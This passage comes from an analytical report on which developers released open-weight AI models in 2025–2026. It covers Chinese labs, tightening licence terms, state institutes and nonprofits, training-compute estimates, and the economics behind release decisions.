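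Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the year, so scores from different months aren't comparable. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a harder version of the tests in November, which doesn't show that Qwen3.8-Max is the better model.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek, then little known, published V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. R1 had an MIT licence, whereas the first version of V3 had a custom licence with restrictions on use. About a month after V3 came out, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars, according to RedMonk.

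Several other Chinese developers published large models over the next six months. Lambert's timeline lists Alibaba's Qwen3 family in April 2025, MiniMax-M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July. Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 at the end of June.

DeepSeek's success was only part of the reason Chinese developers release weights. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023. Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later Kimi models because the first, which was closed, attracted so little interest, according to the blog Interconnected (no relation to Interconnects).

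The leading open model changed often in 2026. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) identifies Z.ai's GLM-5 as the leader in February. Alibaba published Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, the same month. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 along with its weights in the first half of the year. By late May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest ECI score of any open model, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June.

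Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It offered the model through its own services on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot also published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world at the time, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

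K3's release lag of eleven days was longer than usual. In his July podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert says that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours, days or perhaps a week of finishing a model. His guest, Florian Brand, says that companies planning to host an open model now often get the weights in advance so that their software is ready on the first day. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so hosts had a lot to prepare.

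The delay also had commercial value for Moonshot. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* points out that anyone who wanted to try K3 during those days had to use Moonshot's app or API, so interest in the model brought the company customers. Both explanations are plausible. An eleven-day delay is too short to matter much to an estimate, but a delay of several months would matter.

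### Alibaba's Max models

For more than two years, Alibaba released models in much the same way as Google. It published the weights of many Qwen models but kept the largest ones, called Max, closed. Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this division back to Alibaba's first generation of models. Alibaba offered Qwen-Max-0428 in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in 2025 only through its chat site and API. When it presented Qwen2.5-Max, it used its own Qwen2.5-72B as the open model for comparison.

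By mid-2026 Alibaba seemed to be publishing fewer weights. Alderson observed in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that it was releasing more models on its API first, and some only on the API. He warned that within a year most of the best models from developers that had published weights might no longer be open.

In mid-July, shortly after Kimi K3's debut, Alibaba offered paying customers a preview of Qwen 3.8 and promised to publish the weights soon. According to The Decoder, the announcement was probably meant in part to draw attention from K3. Alibaba launched the full Qwen3.8-Max in early August and published the weights on 13 August. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) calls it the first Max model with public weights.

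The downloadable model differs slightly from the one Alibaba sells. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max adds image input, the option to answer without reasoning first, and a default context of one million tokens. The public version defaults to 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million. It still counts as a release of the flagship because the hosted product is based on it. Anyone estimating a skill that depends on images should score the public version separately.

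Alibaba's change of policy shows that a company with a long record of closed flagships can still release one. But this was only one release, and Alibaba made it while a competitor's open model was getting a lot of attention. On 4 December Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model from the next generation. It published small models throughout the years when Max was closed, so this is weak evidence about whether it will publish the largest Qwen4.

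### Releases since August

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after the vetted-partner and API stages that Tse and colleagues describe. Brand says Z.ai has been releasing a better model every month or two, close to the pace of the closed developers.

DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash on 10 September, with the weights available at once. It is DeepSeek's best model for now, though a larger V4.1-Pro is due to follow. It outperformed the older V4-Pro in tests by several parties, so DeepSeek began to phase out V4-Pro and send its users' requests to V4.1 Flash. "Flash" usually means a smaller sibling, and DeepSeek (2026) calls this the smallest model in a new family. An estimator who dismissed it for that reason would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had stopped publishing flagships.

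DeepSeek improved the model on 17 October. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that the new version scored 45 points on the Artificial Analysis index, second among large open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 at the time. According to the article, the model often gives a wrong answer when it should respond "I don't know".

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, the last day of the period it had promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as the company's flagship. It is the same size as K3 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and well above GPT-6 Astra. On Artificial Analysis's general index, however, the model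 was eighteen points behind the leader.

Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's cyber skills by removing cybersecurity data from its training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the final version solved 81% of the problems on a hard exploit-writing benchmark, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. This makes no difference if frontier models are defined by general ability, and Moonshot published its flagship. But under a definition based on a cyber skill, the published model may fall short even though Moonshot could have trained one that qualified. Others can also train the published model on cybersecurity data, which may restore some of the missing skill.

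MiniMax introduced M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports that MiniMax plans to publish the weights, but they weren't out on 4 December. MiniMax has until 3 June 2027 to publish them within the six-month limit. Brand had predicted in July that MiniMax would surprise people with a very large model by the end of the year, while Lambert doubted that the company was still trying to compete at the frontier. MiniMax says M4 ranks first among open models on several tests. If independent testers confirm it is close to the frontier, MiniMax will join the list of capable developers.

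Other Chinese companies publish weights too. The speech-technology company iFlytek published Spark-X2.6, a 293-billion-parameter model, in October (Global Times, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, 2026). Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a model with about a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips and introduced a successor, LongCat-2.5, in November. Lambert considers Meituan's models strong but says developers elsewhere have not embraced them. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, publishes its MiMo models under the MIT licence. These companies add many more names to the list of Chinese developers that release weights, but they add much less to the chance of a frontier release.

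### ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its main models through its chatbot Doubao and its cloud service. In August 2025 it released the weights of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 license. Seed-OSS was far smaller than the models ByteDance sells, and it is too old to count under a twelve-month rule. ByteDance isn't known to have released the weights of its flagship Seed models, including Seed 2.0 from early 2026.

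ByteDance may be missing from the December list of capable developers because its models are closed. People outside China know Chinese models mainly by downloading them, so closed ones get fewer outside tests. ByteDance has the money to train a strong model, and an estimator should give it a fair chance of being able to train a frontier model and a low propensity to release the weights. Leaving it out makes Chinese developers look more uniformly open than they are.

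Baidu changed its policy twice. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better and cheaper to use than open ones. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models, and on 30 June it published ERNIE 4.5 in several sizes under Apache 2.0. But it introduced its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, in November 2025 through its own app and API, and isn't known to have published the weights since.

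Tencent has become more open, at least in its licences. Brand says that the licences for Tencent's Hunyuan models used to exclude users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under new leadership, the company published a model of roughly 250 billion parameters with an Apache 2.0 licence. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) mentions Tencent's newest model, Hy4, in an article about open models but doesn't say whether the weights are available, so Hy4 shouldn't count as a release until someone confirms that they are.

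### Which of them count as releasers

Moonshot has the clearest record. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. K3.1 Pro would therefore have met even a three-month limit on the day of its release, which no model from a big technology firm or a startup outside China did in the same twelve months. By 3 December it had fallen just outside that limit, so Moonshot isn't on the three-month list of capable developers. A six-month limit avoids this omission.

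Alibaba very probably meets the six-month limit too. A model as good as Kimi K3 would have been 112 days behind when the Qwen weights came out on 13 August, about seventy days inside the limit. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba's model ranked second among open models on the Artificial Analysis index that month, presumably just behind K3. It would have missed the limit only if it were much weaker than its rank suggests.

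DeepSeek passes at one year and may or may not pass at six months. A model exactly as good as K3 would have been 177 days behind on 17 October, just under six months. DeepSeek's updated model was second among large open models that month, but it isn't clear whether it was better or worse than K3.

Z.ai qualifies under a one-year limit. Its GLM-5.3 was probably near the six-month limit for cyber skills, but it scored only half as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on the general index in November. Under a six-month limit, Moonshot and Alibaba are fairly safe to count as Chinese releasers, and two others are doubtful. MiniMax is pending, Xiaomi and Tencent are unresolved because they lack comparable scores, and Baidu and ByteDance don't count.

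Counting the developers that release weights also obscures how much their models differ in capability. In November, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored fifteen points higher than GLM-5.3 on the same index. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the public would still have had Kimi K3 and several other strong Chinese models, but the best open model would have been noticeably further behind the frontier.

### How the licences have tightened

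While Chinese developers were publishing larger models, several of them attached stricter terms.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Nobody | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million in any twelve months | Same display rule |
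| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Companies that sell access to models or an "AI work assistant", with revenue above $50 million in any twelve months | Same display rule |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Nobody | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Companies with revenue above $10 billion, which need a security review | None known |
| MiniMax M3 (2026) | Companies with revenue above $20 million a year | Use restrictions |
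| DeepSeek's current models | Nobody | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |

Moonshot's K2 licence was the MIT licence with one extra paragraph, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer presents the K3 licence as a version of MIT, and that it describes K3 as "open weight" and never as open source.

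The important addition in the K3 license is a requirement for companies that host the model for others. If such a company and its affiliates together exceed the revenue limit, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use, according to the full text in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* repository. The requirement doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a feature of their own product or pass requests to a host. Internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners are free for companies of any size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same two main conditions.

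Alibaba's licence has a higher revenue limit but covers more kinds of business, because it also restricts AI work assistants. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. So it gives away the model that many people can run themselves, and tries to collect money from companies that host the Max model, which those people can't run. The Max licence is only partly a tightening, because Alibaba had not released the weights of earlier Max models.

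MiniMax's terms have also varied. BestHub reports that M2.7's licence allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes and required commercial users to get written permission. People argued about whether a programmer who ran the model privately to write code for work counted as a commercial user. M3's revenue limit appears to be more generous, but Brand says that MiniMax's licences have become more restrictive overall, so M4's terms are hard to predict.

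### What the new terms change

The K3 licence mostly affects cloud companies. Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every company that resells models already exceeds it. Hosts from Amazon's cloud to small specialists therefore have to make a deal with Moonshot, which will probably get a share of their revenue. Moonshot also needs the hosts, since a shortage of computing power forced it to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after K3's launch.

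So far the terms haven't stopped companies from offering K3. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, whereas outside hosts have often undercut DeepSeek, whose licence imposes no conditions on them. One would expect such prices if hosts have to pay Moonshot a share, though a model of K3's size is also expensive to run.

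The agreements also give governments something to regulate. It is unclear whether American courts would let the government forbid a US company from simply downloading a file. A contract with a Chinese company is a transaction, and Interconnected argues that existing sanctions and trade powers would more clearly cover it. A US order could then remove K3 from American clouds without affecting copies people had already downloaded.

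The new terms don't change which developers count as releasing frontier weights, since anyone can still download K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. They are more useful as evidence about future releases. They suggest that both companies want to earn more from their largest models, which they could do by licensing the weights to hosts or by no longer publishing them. Alderson expected developers to stop publishing, but so far that has not happened. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both came out in the months after he wrote, with public weights but also with the commercial restrictions he expected.

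### The reasons developers give

In a July 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its work. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that a company's lasting strength is its team. He added that publishing is more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earns respect and helps attract talented people. Few other Chinese developers have backed a stated motive with a consistent release record.

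DeepSeek also has a practical reason to release its weights, which is that other companies can then host the model for users DeepSeek couldn't serve itself. In its announcement of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek says that it wants to expand deployment by various means, and it invites anyone with about 2,000 GPUs and suitable storage to get in touch. A month later its own service was down for about five hours, which some experts blamed on a shortage of computing power, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. In October, however, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from outside investors, according to Peng (2026), *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Those investors may be less patient with a policy based on culture.

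Moonshot presents its releases as a contribution to "open intelligence". Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told People's Daily that Chinese open models are becoming a standard of comparison for developers worldwide and an important subject of study for research institutions abroad. His emphasis on influence and reputation fits Interconnected's account of why the company gave up on closed models. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using its open models.

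This motive could weaken now that Moonshot is well known. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue by June and might go public in as little as six months. Moonshot has published two flagship models since then, so that hasn't happened yet.

Alibaba appears to release weights to attract customers to its cloud business, though this is clearer from its products than from its statements. The model card for the open Qwen3.8 directs anyone who doesn't want to run the model themselves to Alibaba's cloud. Lambert thinks the small Qwen models have been especially good for that business because they get programmers used to working with Alibaba. He also thinks Alibaba's largest models have been less impressive than its small ones, which would mean Alibaba loses less by giving the largest ones away.

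People's Daily lists the usual ways to earn money from open models: hosting them, selling agent platforms and fine-tuning them for customers. It is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and promotes Chinese technology, so it has little reason to dwell on whether these businesses are profitable.

Baidu is the clearest example of why a developer's stated reasons don't reliably predict what it will release. In February 2025 Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown that opening the best models helps them spread, because people are curious to try them. That reason still applied nine months later, when Baidu introduced ERNIE 5.0 without publishing its weights.

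## Release records of state research institutes and nonprofits

State research institutes and nonprofits rarely depend on selling access to their models, and they publish nearly everything they train, often with the training data and code. But they seldom train models near the frontier. None of the nine organisations in the table was among the capable developers in December 2026, even at the one-year bar.

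| Organisation | Largest known run | Operations | Published besides weights | Level at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Emu3.5, 2025 | At least 2 × 10^24 | Code for running it | Not comparable (images and video) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM-104B, 2023 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Technical report only, no weights | Near ChatGPT on its own tests |
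| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), UAE | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Part of the training text | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI), UAE | K2-V2, 2025, and K2-Horizon 32B, 2026 | About 5 × 10^24 each | Data, code, logs, checkpoints | K2-Horizon's flagship: about a year behind |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Data recipe, code, checkpoints | More than a year behind |
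| Ai2, US | Olmo 32B models, 2025 | About 1.2 × 10^24 | Data, code, logs, checkpoints | Probably more than a year behind |
| Marin, US | Marin 32B, 2025 | About 1.2 × 10^24 | Data, code, logs, checkpoints | Probably more than a year behind |
| BigScience, international | BLOOM, 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Code, logs, some of the data | No better than GPT-3, from 2020 |
| EleutherAI, international | GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022 | 6 × 10^22 | Data, code, checkpoints | Below GPT-3 |

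The operation counts are estimates from a standard rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

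### The UAE and Switzerland

MBZUAI currently comes closest to the frontier. On 3 September 2026, its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) launched K2-Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. For the later stages of training, IFM published the programs that generate the data but not the data itself.

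IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* page shows its largest model equaling or beating Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test for which both have scores, but losing to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, on 14 of 17 tests. IFM calls the model competitive with closed frontier models, but its comparison includes GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 and leaves out stronger models such as Claude Fable 5. Nemotron was probably within a year of the frontier in June, so K2-Horizon may have been just within a year of it when it came out. That would make MBZUAI a releaser under the recommended rule, but K2-Horizon had probably fallen more than a year behind by December.

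Its predecessor was further behind. *K2-V2* (2025) describes it as the strongest fully open model in December 2025, but says only that it approached Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released in April.

TII, also in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B for about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and released it in September 2023. Its benchmark scores generally fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT had launched with GPT-3.5 nine months earlier, so Falcon was probably within a year of the frontier. TII didn't stay that close, and the models it released over the next two years had at most 34 billion parameters.

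Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Training the 70-billion-parameter version took about six million hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips. It was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year old and had trailed the best closed models.

Training Apertus took slightly more operations than training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came within two ECI points of GPT-5 four months later. Lack of computing power therefore can't fully explain why Apertus was so far behind. Moonshot had newer methods and a more efficient design. The Swiss team also accepted limits that most companies don't, such as leaving out text from websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away. It trained the model on more than a thousand languages, which is valuable to their speakers but does little for scores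 on mostly English tests.

### The Chinese institutes' unpublished models

BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory provide the best counterexamples to the claim that such organisations release everything.

In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It published several smaller models from the same programme but isn't known to have published the full weights of the largest. It has since released the weights of many models, including its Aquila language models and Emu3.5.

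Two years later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners described InternLM, a model with 104 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. They reported that it beat ChatGPT on several exams but trailed GPT-4. The laboratory released a 7-billion-parameter version in July 2023 and a 20-billion-parameter version in September. It apparently did not release the weights of the original model, possibly because one of the partners, SenseTime, sells AI services.

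Google likewise releases smaller models, as Gemma, and keeps its strongest model, Gemini, closed. Both Chinese cases are old, and the laboratory has since published larger models, such as Intern-S1 in 2025. But Intern-S1 was built on Alibaba's Qwen3, so it shows less about what the laboratory would do with a strong model it had trained from scratch. The same is true of the first K2 Think from the UAE, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* reports that the second version was the first to be open from end to end.

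### Nonprofits and volunteer groups

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, took about a fifth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Its Pythia models, from 2023, are smaller but probably more influential. The largest has 12 billion parameters and took about 72,000 A100 GPU-hours to train. EleutherAI trained models of different sizes on the same data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each, so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training.

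BigScience brought together more than a thousand researchers to train BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The run took about 1.1 million A100 hours and used slightly more operations than training GPT-3 had. When BLOOM came out in July 2022, GPT-3 was two years old and Google had already trained PaLM with about six times as much computation as BLOOM.

Marin, led by Stanford professor Percy Liang, works in public from the start. It posts its experiments before running them, including those that later fail, so it has little left to release when a model is finished.

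Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has the longest continuous release record among the nonprofits. It has published the Olmo models with their data and code since February 2024. Nathan Lambert, who helped build them, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that they were "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. He thinks they were influential anyway, because researchers could study how they were made.

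### K2-Horizon's computing power compared with GPT-4's

K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model took more computing power than the 375-billion-parameter flagship. The flagship uses only 23.6 billion parameters at a time and read 17.0 trillion tokens, which makes about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model uses all of its parameters. *K2-Horizon* gives their number as 32.2 billion, not counting those that convert text to numbers and back, and the model read 23.8 trillion tokens:

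6 × (32.2 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four and a half times as much computing power as was used for K2-Horizon 32B, which came out three and a half years later. The gap with newer models is much larger. Epoch's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as for K2-Horizon 32B.

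These figures allow a rough cost estimate. If Nvidia's H200 chips, which IFM used, ran at 40% of their top speed, the K2-Horizon run would take about 3.2 million chip-hours and the Grok 4 run about 350 million. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, K2-Horizon would cost $8 million and Grok 4 nearly $900 million.

Neither figure includes staff, earlier experiments or discarded work. While training the flagship, for example, IFM's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually because the model's errors had suddenly jumped. They restarted one stretch from the same point more than 40 times before they got past it by going back further.

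### Why they release

Funders often support these organisations partly because of their openness. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia, for example, fund a project under which Ai2 "will develop truly open AI models", according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page.

Governments also want the prestige of an open release. MBZUAI presents K2-Horizon as evidence of the UAE's leadership in AI systems "developed by national institutions and shared openly with the world". According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, IFM's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to set a standard for a truly open release and show policymakers that a model can be both open and competitive. A closed model from a little-known institute would probably have attracted much less attention, as Moonshot found with its first Kimi.

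Researchers also benefit from releases, since they build their reputations on work that others can check and use. Ai2 says that outsiders working with its data and models have found gaps in medical knowledge and traced where reasoning abilities came from. Its researchers get credit for making those studies possible, which they would not get if Ai2 had kept the data and models private.

The organisations also lose little by releasing their models, because few people would pay for models that are worse than free alternatives. Like Tarn Labs in its early years, they have never had to decide whether to release a frontier model. A public mandate to release models might last longer than a startup's policy, since a public institute has no investors to repay. But a government with one of the world's best models might consider it too valuable or too dangerous to share.

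### Restrictive licences and late data

TII first released Falcon 40B, in May 2023, under a licence that required a 10% royalty from businesses earning more than $1 million a year from the model. After criticism, it switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence within days. It then released the larger Falcon 180B under terms that required its permission to host the model as a shared service, a condition similar to those Moonshot and Alibaba adopted three years later. Although TII was government-owned, it therefore kept more commercial rights over its most valuable model than over its smaller ones.

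BigScience's licence for BLOOM, by contrast, lets businesses use the model but forbids certain harmful uses, such as giving medical advice. Neither licence changes the score under the recommended rule.

IFM was late with some of the material it had promised for K2-Horizon. In *K2 Horizon*, Cornelißen (2026) found that two linked datasets were not publicly accessible the day after the launch. The flagship's page said that its intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". The final version of the 32-billion-parameter model wasn't ready either, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* page. By November, *K2-Horizon* listed links to all of this material except one of the two datasets, the one for the middle stage of training. The flagship's weights were available from the first day, so its release lag was zero.

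### Ai2's funding and staff in 2026

In March 2026, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left the roughly 200-person institute. Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that nonprofits struggle to do "extreme-scale model work". He and his fellow directors were weighing whether to spend charitable money on keeping up with the technology giants.

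By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees in the group that builds Microsoft's own advanced models, including the core of the team that trained the fully open Olmo models. Microsoft kept its one well-known large model closed. The hires may make Microsoft more likely to reach the frontier, but they are weak evidence that it will publish weights if it does.

People who spoke to GeekWire said that changes in funding contributed to the departures. Ai2's founder, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, died in 2018, and the institute now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation he planned. The foundation used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget but now considers individual proposals. *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, a blog post by the investment firm Heavybit, describes the foundation as turning from frontier open models to applied AI.

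Hilf said that Ai2 had full funding for all its 2026 programmes. The NSF and Nvidia are paying $152 million over five years for the open-model project, and in May Ai2 started using the project's new computing cluster near Austin, GeekWire reported. But even if Ai2 spent all $152 million on renting chips at $2.50 an hour, it would get only about a sixth of the chip-hours estimated above for Grok 4.

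Ai2's recent releases are much smaller. On 30 November it published Olmicro, five research models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A day later, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a 4-billion-parameter research agent. New funding has also gone to applied science. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*, reports that Google is giving the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a tool that projects climate change. Ai2 has not given up on larger models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, training code for large mixtures of experts, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model with it.

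### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that a group of companies will eventually have to pay for open models near the frontier. He calls this "the only long-term stable path" to well-funded models close to the best.

Lambert expects the cost of training to rise from millions of dollars to billions, which he thinks is more than nonprofits can pay. Companies can pay it, but the better their models become, the more they can earn by keeping them closed, so he expects more companies to release small models and fewer to release models near the frontier. He also expects many businesses to come to depend on open models and want a secure supply, which they could afford by sharing the cost. If a model cost $2 billion, ten members would each pay $200 million, and fifty would each pay $40 million. In return, members might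 get early access or a say in matters such as the model's size.

Nvidia's coalition is an early version of the consortium Lambert proposes, but Nvidia provides most of the money. Lambert worries that Nvidia could pull back if its models competed too well with its largest customers, if its chip profits fell, or if it decided to keep a very powerful model for itself. He also doubts his own proposal, because training a model takes a team with a clear focus and a consortium would have to serve many members who want different things.

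A more serious problem, raised by a reader on Interconnects, is that members that train their own models would want the shared one to stay slightly worse and would keep their best methods and people for themselves. Competitors can cooperate on the Linux operating system because they compete on the products they build around it, but a frontier developer's advantage comes from the model itself.

This objection is strong against a consortium of AI developers but much weaker against a group of banks, manufacturers and software companies that only use models, since they would all benefit from a better one. But those companies would have to hire a team able to train it, competing with employers like Microsoft, and explain to their shareholders why they were paying for weights that their competitors could download for free. Early access might be worth $40 million to some of these companies, but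 probably not to fifty of them.

So far, open models near the frontier haven't needed a consortium. Since Lambert made his argument, Moonshot and Alibaba have each published a model that was probably less than six months behind the frontier. Smaller companies have also found funding. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Arcee bet much of its remaining cash on a single 33-day training run, and that Nvidia has invested in the open-weight startups Reflection, Thinking Machines and Poolside. Lambert acknowledged in a later Interconnects post that there were few signs yet of rising costs driving companies out of training.

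His argument is about the long term, so a few good months don't refute it. Much of the American money also comes from Nvidia, as he feared. But a consortium would have to find members, agree on terms, hire a team and complete a training run before it could release anything, so an estimate for the next year can leave it out.

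## How revenue and distance from the frontier affect release

Publishing a model's weights limits how a company can recover the cost of building it. A company that sells access to the model gives competitors a free copy of its main product when it releases the weights. A company that earns its money from other products loses less, and may sell more of them. Economists who study release also expect a developer to become less willing to publish as its model pulls ahead of the free alternatives, because customers will then pay more for it.

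Most of the important release decisions of 2026 fit these expectations. The main exception is Moonshot, which sells access to its models but still released the weights of the year's best open ones.

### The complement argument

The argument that companies selling a complement to their model will release its weights has four premises:

1. People use the model more when the weights are public than when they have to buy access.
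2. The extra use raises demand for something else the company sells.
3. The company gets enough of that demand itself, instead of losing it to competitors that sell the same thing.
4. The resulting profit is larger than what the company could have earned from selling access, plus the cost of any help that the release gives its competitors.

Suppose a company makes $40 billion a year from its main business and could make $1 billion from selling access to its model. If releasing the weights would cost it 80% of the access profit, the main business would have to grow by only 2% to make up for the loss. If the next model is good enough to earn $10 billion from access, the main business would have to grow by 20%. The same company could therefore sensibly release the weights of one model and withhold those of the next.

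| Main business | What free weights could help it sell | Weakest point of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising (Meta) | Advertising in its own apps, if outsiders improve the model behind them | People who run the model elsewhere see no adverts |
| Cloud (Amazon, Alibaba) | Computing power | Customers can run the model on another cloud |
| Chips (Nvidia) | Chips | Closed models run on its chips too |
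| Consulting (IBM) | Advice and software | Consultants can use another developer's open model |
| Model access (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Very little | The free weights replace the product |

The link is least direct for advertising. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines brings Meta no advertising income. Meta benefits only if outsiders improve the model, or the tools around it, in ways Meta can use in its own products. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, looked for such work after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. He compared about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, where programmers share code, with about 4,800 contributors to projects unrelated to AI. Depending on the method, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group. It had already been growing faster before the release, and GPT-4 came out less than three weeks later, so LLaMA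 may have caused only part of the rise. Habibi also didn't measure how much of the work was useful to Meta.

Cloud companies have a simpler reason to release weights, because anyone who runs an open model needs computing power, which these companies sell. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers for hosting them. But competition between hosts keeps the profit down. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models on the marketplace OpenRouter cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use. They attribute this to the many companies that can host the same open model.

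A developer can use the licence to keep some of that money. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open. Moonshot set the same limit for Kimi K3.

Nvidia needs no such licence, since it sells chips to most of the clouds that might host the model. The newsletter A Letter a Day cites Nvidia's $26 billion for open models as an example of "layer defense", in which a company with a strong position in one layer of an industry pays for open projects in another so that nobody can charge much there. However, Nvidia gains nothing when a customer switches from a closed model to an open one if both run on Nvidia chips. It gains if free models increase total use, or if they spread demand among buyers with less power to bargain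 or to choose other chips.

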